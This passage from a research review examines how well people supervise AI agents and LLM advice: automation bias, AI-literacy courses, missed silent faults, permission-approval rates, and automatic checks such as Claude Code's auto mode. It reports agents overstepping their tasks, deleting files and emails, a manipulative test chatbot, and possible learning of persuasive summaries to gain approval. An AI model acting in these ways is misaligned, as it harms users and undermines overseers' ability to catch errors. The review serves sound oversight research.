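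The same team has since tried changing what physicians see on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, produced by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

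The traffic light directed attention to the advice most likely to be wrong, which Skitka's "Verify" prompt did not do. This targeting probably explains much of the benefit, although the trial did not test the light separately from the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy. The method also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes. Still, the result shows that a change to the screen can help people who have already had training.

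People may also find it hard to tell when an AI system has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then asked them to diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. This study had no untrained group either.

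### Do AI-literacy courses change behaviour?

The few randomised trials of AI-literacy training show that it can change people's behaviour as well as their test scores, but they do not show that it makes people better at telling right advice from wrong.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this most directly. They randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time.

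Reading the text did not significantly reduce this figure, and it made students more likely to reject correct recommendations. In operator terms, the training raised the false-stop rate without clearly raising the catch rate. But a short text is one of the weakest forms of training, so this result is weak evidence about longer or more practical courses.

Fan, Ge and colleagues had more success with an interactive tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). Participants played a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating model answers and choosing between responses to earn a reward. Some of the examples showed how a model can manipulate people. The control group watched a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, give money for no stated reason, or choose a featured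 hotel.

The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from about 51 to 55 out of 70. It also reduced the odds that the chatbot would persuade them by 42%, though the interval runs from 4% to 65%. If the chatbot persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who took the tutorial. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a loss of trust probably does not explain the difference.

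This is evidence that a short course can change behaviour, at least a few minutes later. But resisting persuasion is different from spotting a mistake. The chatbot had less success in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade of anything. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot than those who had watched the video, which hints that they became more discerning. However, this leaves out everyone who refused, so it is not a fair comparison of the two groups.

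Some trials do not measure behaviour. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults to see an animation, a set of images or neither, and analysed the answers of 592 people. Both the animation and the images reduced people's stated intention to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems and did not change their intention to ask about less risky ones. That is the right pattern, but the trial did not check what people asked ChatGPT when they were next ill.

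*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a study in a French school, measured behaviour in more detail, although it assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random. Some pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, where they practised judging and improving prompts and answers. Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

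Pupils who had attended the workshop rejected 48% of the poor prompts, compared with 33% for the other pupils. They also rejected slightly more of the good ones, 26% compared with 21%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3.

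These changes are larger than one might expect from a two-hour workshop, and the practice may be why it worked better than the text that Puppart and Aru used. But the classes may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. On a measure that combines rejecting poor prompts with accepting good ones, the workshop group's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on a problem once they had noticed it.

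Before the test, the pupils answered questions about how well they understood ChatGPT, including whether they knew its limits. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems.

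## What do people miss when they supervise agents, and does practice help?

People who supervise AI agents often miss faults that produce no visible failure, and they usually feel confident when they miss them. In the most detailed experiment, programmers fixed 28% of such faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their early results. The experiment can't show what caused the improvement. Most studies of training people to work with agents have measured teamwork and scores, not whether people catch more of an agent's mistakes.

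### Faults that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks. A coding agent wrote the code straight into the file. Participants could read it, run it on their own examples, question the agent or change the code themselves. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, but the researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

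Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, silently faulty in another and visibly faulty in the third. Visibly faulty code failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem, while silently faulty code passed. For example, one task required the agent to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

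Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they had fixed the fault and 4.1 when they had not.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for faults they fixed and 3.5 for faults they missed. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough in the task where they succeeded. A company that wants operators to judge their own reviews should therefore ask how carefully they checked compared with usual, not how sure they are. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time probably went into repairing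 the code.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain most of the misses. In 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 they tested something that could plausibly go wrong in that task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. Participants failed to recognise this evidence five times. Their main difficulty was deciding what to check, so telling operators to check more would achieve little.

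That may be why skill at the underlying work mattered. Participants who described themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not clearly related to success. If this holds more widely, an employer may gain more by choosing operators who could do the agent's work themselves than by teaching everyone how agents behave.

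### Why did the second round go better?

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The table shows how far they got in checking in each round.

| Step reached in tasks with a silent fault | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 92% | 91% |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 42% | 57% |
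| Recognised the fault | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the fault | 28% | 51% |

People seem to have checked better in the second round, though they did not check more often. The increases in recognising and fixing faults remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, but the increases in the two earlier steps could be due to chance.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks. The improvement was much larger than the median gain of 2.7 percentage points from feedback to clinicians, but feedback may not explain all of it. By the second round, participants had also practised with the software and with this kind of task, and they may have begun to expect faults. One person who had failed a task without realising it said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

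Everyone saw their results, so it is unclear how much people would have improved without seeing them. The study could have measured the effect of practice with a second group that did both rounds without seeing any results, and the effect of expecting faults with a third group told only that some of the code contained hidden faults.

The explanation matters because the three effects would carry over differently to work. Someone who has learned to test refunds separately can keep doing so, but someone who merely expects a trap will probably relax after a week of good work from the agent. In the experiment, two of every three tasks contained a fault, so suspicion was justified far more often than it would be with a reliable agent.

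Seeing their results also did not make participants better judges of their own work. Their average confidence on tasks with a silent fault was 4.2 in the first round and 4.1 in the second.

### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This might mean that a failure makes people careful until a single success makes them careless again.

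However, the second figure, 9%, comes from only six people and looks suspiciously low. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent faults, so if the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level. The six may just have been worse at finding faults. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty but describe the result as suggestive.

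It also conflicts with the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which students who had seen a wrong diagnosis were still checking carefully after about 20 correct ones. Those students had been told to check every diagnosis and knew which readings to open, whereas the programmers had to work out what to test, which may be harder to keep up. How long an operator stays alert after a real failure at work is unknown.

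### A better display saved time but caught no more errors

Operators might find more errors if the agent's log were easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explored this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

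The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps alongside summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Six times, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants also found the log long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

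The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. Each design was used with different tasks, so the gap may have little to do with the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Checking whether the overall process looks reasonable can miss a mistake in a single step, as can approving a high-level plan.

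For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the existing display and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one.

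Participants were barely more accurate with the new display, judging 77% of answers correctly compared with 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that the gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

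The new display made people more confident, most of all when they were mistaken. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The display's green ticks may be partly responsible, because they appeared beside every requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was wrong.

A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy, and saving 40 seconds per error is useful to someone with a long queue. But an operator who feels more confident without being more accurate may stop looking for errors sooner.

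### When research strengthens belief in a wrong answer

An operator can also check the agent's claims against sources other than its log. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, reports two experiments on how well people do this. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first worked through a tutorial, typically for about 18 minutes, which included ways to expose a model's weaknesses, such as asking it for specific facts before asking for its opinion. For each question, they guessed, discussed it with a language model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting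 all its answers. Everyone took the tutorial, so the experiment does not show whether it helped.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not clearly higher. Making people consider the opposite answer may therefore be worth including in training, but the benefit appeared in an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

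People had far more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They first saw an answer and explanation from a stronger model and knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of points to check, written by the same model. These participants scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Participants would again have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

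After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who joined later and earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. But their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. That is plausible, but the questions were hard for non-experts, and some of the sources may have misled people regardless of what they already believed. Ten other freelancers did the research without seeing the model's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others did worse than nearly all of them. The group was too small and varied to show how much harm came from seeing the model's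 answer first.

These participants judged answers rather than actions, but a reviewer faces a similar problem when an agent hands over finished work with a persuasive summary. Giving the reviewer more time may not be enough. Having the reviewer decide what a correct result should look like before opening the agent's version might help, though neither experiment tested this.

### How often do people approve what agents ask?

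In ordinary use, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that operators are careless. If 3% of requests were harmful, a perfect operator would approve the other 97%. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests they can be critical. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or care more about it.

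Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain some of this fall, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it.

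Anthropic published these figures to support a feature that replaces most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and people might be more careful when their own files are at risk.

Another experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who relied on permission requests stopped 60% of the requests in which the agent was exceeding its task and approved the other 40%. The two experiments used different commands and people, and their results differ too much to treat either figure as the normal human catch rate.

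In the same experiment, people who wrote their own rules for the agent in advance protected themselves less well than those who relied on requests. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach, with an interval from 10 to 40 points. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, but the result was similar once more people had joined that group. This suggests that a course on setting permissions needs to teach operators which rules to write, not just to write some.

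Reports of real damage suggest that many people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do, which operator training cannot fix.

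### Does experience make people more careful?

People who regularly review agents' work get plenty of practice but often little feedback. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to software projects. As reviewers gained experience, the share of reviews in which they approved the code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

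This looks like growing complacency, but the agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. The figures count decisions, not the faults that got through, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did say they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure.

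Experienced users may also supervise differently. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which could be a sensible use of attention if they can step in before harm occurs.

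*From Delegation to Action Approval* also notes that little is known about whether people with a better understanding of security risks approve actions more carefully. Many courses for operators are based on the assumption that they do.

### Training people to work with agents

Researchers have tested a few ways of training people to work with agents, mostly to make the two more productive together. Two pilot studies in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) used a design challenge to compare scaffolded practice, in which beginners get guidance on how to use an agent's help, with learning at their own pace. Guidance led to much stronger teamwork with the agent but did not improve performance on the task.

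*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a logistics game, again found stronger teamwork after guided practice, and this time the teams also tended to score higher. Using the agent had the greatest effect when the stakes were highest.

None of these outcomes measures safety. Good teamwork in this research largely means regularly using the agent, and a player who has learned to rely on an agent more may be no better at noticing its mistakes. The finding about timing is more relevant to supervision because operators also have to choose when to pay attention, although the players were choosing when to get help from the agent rather than when to doubt it.

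*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting to know an agent before working with it. Sixty people played a game in which they and an agent each flew an aircraft to identify targets and weapons. Beforehand, 20 read a six-page description of how the agent made decisions and its strengths and weaknesses, 20 played a practice round with the agent, and 20 got only basic instructions.

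Both kinds of preparation changed how people played. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, and prepared players were quicker to give it the dangerous job of identifying weapons. However, average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for those who read the description, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for those who did neither. Prepared players also did slightly better on a three-question quiz about how the agent would behave, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

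Reading and practice taught people different things. Readers understood the agent's reasoning better and played more cautiously, though eight of the 20 needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent run by itself, because they had already seen what it did. The researchers recommend combining the two methods, which seems reasonable for operators too, but they did not test the combination.

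Players in the game lost points when an aircraft took damage, but this measured how well the team handled hostile weapons, not whether the player caught the agent doing something wrong. Johnson and colleagues' simulated drone missions came closer to a safety test because they measured whether trained teams could overcome the failures of their supposed AI pilot.

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated broader training in the skills people need to work in a team with an agent. The aim was to help them collaborate better on shared tasks. That could make supervision easier, for instance if people learn to give clearer instructions, but catching an agent's faults is a different skill from collaborating well with it.

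Being deceived might teach caution more directly. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed that an agent had been compromised. Over 90% of those who recognised the risk said they would be more careful, though this is a stated intention, not a change in behaviour.

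## How much can operator training deliver for agent oversight?

Training can probably make operators better at setting an agent's permissions, stopping it, reporting problems and testing work they understand. It is unlikely to help them much with watching an agent for long periods or with faults nobody foresaw. If an agent makes ten errors a week, training its reviewers might prevent fewer than one a week, even on a fairly generous estimate. Most of the protection therefore has to come from changes to the agent and to the operator's job.

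### Tasks that people can learn

Nobody seems to have compared how much training improves each of an operator's tasks, so the best available guide is how closely each task resembles something that training has changed in other jobs.

Setting narrow permissions looks like the most promising skill to teach because, like prescribing a recommended drug, it is a known good practice that an auditor can check. Operators also have plenty of room to improve. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many had allowed any program in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost everything, because a Python program can also delete files. A course could help users who did not realise this, but it would do less for those who knew and wanted fewer interruptions.

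Stopping an agent is a short procedure that people can rehearse. The Meta director whose agent was deleting her emails lost time sending stop commands from her phone, and a practice run might have taught her to go straight to her computer. People also seem to retain procedures they have learned. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers using autopilot. Their manual control was rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at keeping track of where the plane was and at recognising instrument failures.

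Following an escalation procedure is similar. The operator needs to know whom to tell, what to report and whether to pause the agent in the meantime, all of which fits on a card beside the screen.

Operators who know the subject can be taught to test an agent's output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests agents on videos of fruit flies. One scientist checks an analysis of walking by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something went wrong earlier. A colleague who knows flies could learn this check in minutes.

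### Tasks that training is unlikely to fix

Watching an agent for long periods is hard because people's attention runs out, even when they know it will. There is also too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

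Experienced users of Claude Code seem to watch it selectively. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with 750 sessions used full automatic approval over 40% of the time, about twice as often as new users. Experienced users also interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users, but the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

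Unfamiliar faults pose a different problem, because a course can only describe faults that somebody has already found. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team noticed only when they examined how the agent had reached its result. They can now warn others about this shortcut, but the next one may look different. As the spacecraft experiments suggested, practice with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another.

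A course about AI helps operators least with judging work outside their own expertise. A lawyer who knows how agents fail still cannot tell whether a chemical calculation is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that even experts can rely too much on an agent just outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses one to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An employer can assign the review to someone who knows the subject, or teach the operator the subject, which takes far longer than a course for operators.

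### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives an idea of how much training reviewers could achieve:

Errors stopped by training = actions × error rate × share reviewed × gain in catch rate

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 1% of them are wrong, for a total of 10 errors. If operators review every action and training raises their catch rate by 6 percentage points, training stops 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 more errors a week. If they review only a random 10% of actions, training stops 0.06 more errors a week, or about one every four months.

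The table compares this with changes to the agent. It assumes that untrained operators catch 40% of the errors they review.

| Change | Uncorrected errors per week, all actions reviewed | Uncorrected errors per week, 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Training raises the catch rate from 40% to 46% | 5.4 | 9.54 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Half of the wrong actions become reversible, and someone reverses them in time | 3.0 | 4.8 |

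Halving the agent's error rate prevents five times as many uncorrected errors as training operators does when they review every action, and 80 times as many when they review a tenth. An untrained operator who checked 20% of actions instead of 10% would catch another 0.4 errors a week, but reviewing would take twice as long. Training helps more when operators check the actions most likely to contain errors. If the 10% they check contains half of the errors, training helps them catch 0.3 more errors a week instead of 0.06.

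Making actions reversible may be easier than it sounds. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an operator could focus on about eight of the 1,000 actions each week. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and about half of them were in software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are usually easy to recover. The share would be higher for an office agent that writes to clients, because it can't take back an email that a client has read.

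The 6-point gain is an assumption based on studies of clinicians. It is close to the average effect of courses and of feedback on medical practice, but the median effects of 4 and 2.7 points would stop only 0.4 and 0.27 errors a week. More importantly, the clinical trials mostly measured whether people followed a known recommendation, which is different from noticing a fault. The gain for operators might be close to zero or much larger than 6 points. If training could reproduce the 23-point improvement between the two rounds of Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, it would stop 2.3 of the ten weekly errors.

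The formula also leaves out false stops. The agent takes 990 acceptable actions a week, so if training made operators one percentage point more likely to block each one, they would block about ten more good actions a week while stopping 0.6 more wrong ones.

Training is worth more when errors are expensive. If each error costs a company $5,000, preventing 0.6 errors a week saves about $156,000 a year, which would pay for a good course. Training is also worth more when operators miss faults that are easy to recognise once someone has pointed them out.

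The benefit could be larger still if the course changes how operators set up the agent. Suppose it persuades an extra 6 in every 100 operators to withdraw their agent's permission to delete files permanently. Those agents can no longer permanently delete files by mistake, even in actions nobody reviews or when the operator is tired. A company with only a few hours for training should therefore probably cover permissions first and reviewing second.

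### Giving operators feedback on their decisions

Audit and feedback could be adapted for operators, since agents already log much of what an auditor would need. A company could record which permissions each operator grants, what they approve and reject, how long they take, and whether they open the details first. It could add errors discovered later, such as files someone had to restore, client complaints and corrected invoices. For each error, the auditor would find out who set the task, who approved the action and what they could see at the time.

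*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests several warning signs in such records. An operator may be losing concentration if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated work takes no longer to review than simple work. Another sign is that the operator stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper also recommends comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, because the two can differ. It does not test whether acting on these proposals reduces errors.

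How often a company should report results depends on what it measures. An operator may approve hundreds of actions a month, which is enough to report monthly on how often she opens the file list. Catch rates need far more data because errors are rare. With ten errors a week, all reviewed, an operator who catches 40% in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 25% to 55% in a single month, so a 6-point improvement would be too small to detect. A company would do better to report catch rates for a whole team every few months, and to discuss a serious error with the people involved as soon as someone finds it.

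The method works poorly when nobody knows the right answer. An undetected error counts as a success, so an operator who approves everything may have an excellent record in work where mistakes rarely surface. Blocked actions are also hard to judge because they never happen, so the company may never learn whether the operator prevented harm or only delayed good work.

A company could reduce these problems by having a specialist re-examine a random sample of the operator's approvals and rejections without knowing which were which. The specialist won't always be right, and some tasks have more than one acceptable method. The fly researchers, for example, accepted different ways of deciding when a leg was on the ground. In such cases, it would be fairer to discuss a disagreement than to count it as the operator's error. Seeded errors avoid this difficulty because the company knows where it planted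 them.

Operators may also object to the monitoring, with some justification. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. If managers do, operators have a reason to improve their figures instead of their work, for example by opening every file list without reading it.

The paper raises a further risk if developers use approvals to train the agent. Tired operators tend to approve work that comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, so the agent could learn to write such summaries whether or not the work is good. The paper does not show this happening, but the concern is plausible and is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of quality.

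### Why safety specialists rank training low

Workplace safety specialists rank the ways to control a hazard. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as guards and ventilation, administrative controls, and protective equipment. Training is an administrative control, as are job rotation and rest breaks. The top controls rank higher because they require little action from people.

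For the office agent, elimination would mean not letting it delete anything. Substitution would mean letting it move files to an archive instead. An engineering control might be software that blocks any deletion outside an approved folder. Training the operator to check the folder name would rank below all of these.

Research on accidents at work broadly supports the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when workers did not have to decide to use them. Safety training was ineffective on its own, but the reviewers caution that it may still be essential alongside other measures. The less effective programmes in the review often tried to prevent every kind of injury instead of addressing a specific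 hazard, which is a reason to be wary of general courses on "AI risks".

This evidence has limits. Only 16 of the studies were randomised, the search ended in 2015, and the reviewers describe the evidence on training in particular as limited. The hazard that a saw guard protects against is also more predictable than an agent that plans its own steps.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands provides some direct evidence about agent oversight. The automatic check blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check allowed. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and an automatic check may do worse with an ordinary-looking command that names the wrong client's folder.

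Critics of the hierarchy argue that it is too crude. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) classified 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams at four British hospitals. Thirty-five were administrative controls, which rank as weak in the hierarchy, and only three of those were training. The researchers object that a lecture and a realistic group simulation get the same rank, and argue that a measure's fit with the hazard matters more than its rank. If people make mistakes because they do not know a procedure, teaching it may work better than new equipment.

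The study's point about fit is convincing and supports teaching operators about permissions they have misunderstood. But the study only classified what the hospitals planned and did not measure whether any of it worked, so it does not show that training should rank higher.

A stronger reply is that design measures also fail and need competent people to run them. *Identify Control Options* (2025), from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, notes that even a ventilation system requires training and regular inspections. The same is true of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. If that person gives the agent too much access, every operator who relies on the sandbox is exposed.

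Automatic checks can also leave people with the hardest decisions. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it and cut the share of examples it missed from 12% to 7%. These examples were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so the figures are not failure rates for everyday use. When the check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People therefore make fewer but probably harder decisions, which is a reason to give those who configure the safeguards and handle the exceptions more training than everyone else.

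### Time and authority

Passi and Singh argue that operators can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A training course mostly improves their knowledge of the agent. The developer determines much of what operators can see, and the operators' employer determines how much time and authority they have.

Time is the simplest limit on what training can deliver. If reading the record of one run takes half an hour, as it would for the question about presidents' birthplaces, an operator with 40 runs to review in a morning would need 20 hours. She will have to skip most of the records, however well she has learned to read logs. Her employer could give her fewer runs, or the developer could build a display that shows only the information she needs to make a decision.

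Operators also need permission to use what they have learned. Passi and Singh recommend that employers specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, make it redo the work, or challenge a result before others rely on it. Otherwise, an operator may recognise a problem and still hesitate to stop a run that her manager is waiting for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the person checking the work should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should remove productivity targets that discourage careful review.

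If these conditions aren't met, training can shift blame without preventing harm. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. A compulsory course might make this worse, because after an accident the employer can point to a certificate as evidence that the operator knew what to do. Their evidence comes mainly from close observation of a laboratory, so it does not show how common the problem is. But the same mismatch could arise wherever a company adds oversight to a full-time job.

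### Can using AI erode the skills that operators need?

Operators who hand work to an agent get less practice at doing it themselves, and may become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they were given an AI system that highlights possible growths. In the three months after it was introduced, the system was available on some days and not on others, and the rate in examinations without it was 22.4%.

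The fall of 6 points is as large as the gain from training assumed in the estimate above, so a loss this large could cancel the benefit of a course. But the study compared two periods without a control group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the wider evidence on AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that such studies do not establish how large any loss is or how long it lasts.

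A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the system, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. The results are not precise enough to rule out a fall of roughly 5 percentage points among the experienced doctors.

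Both studies may be right, because the Norwegian researchers tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, but that would be less reassuring for people who operate agents every day, because their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Scientific American also describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, those with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which a reviewer of an agent's work has to do. The trial measured learning from one task, so it does not show that established skills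 decline.

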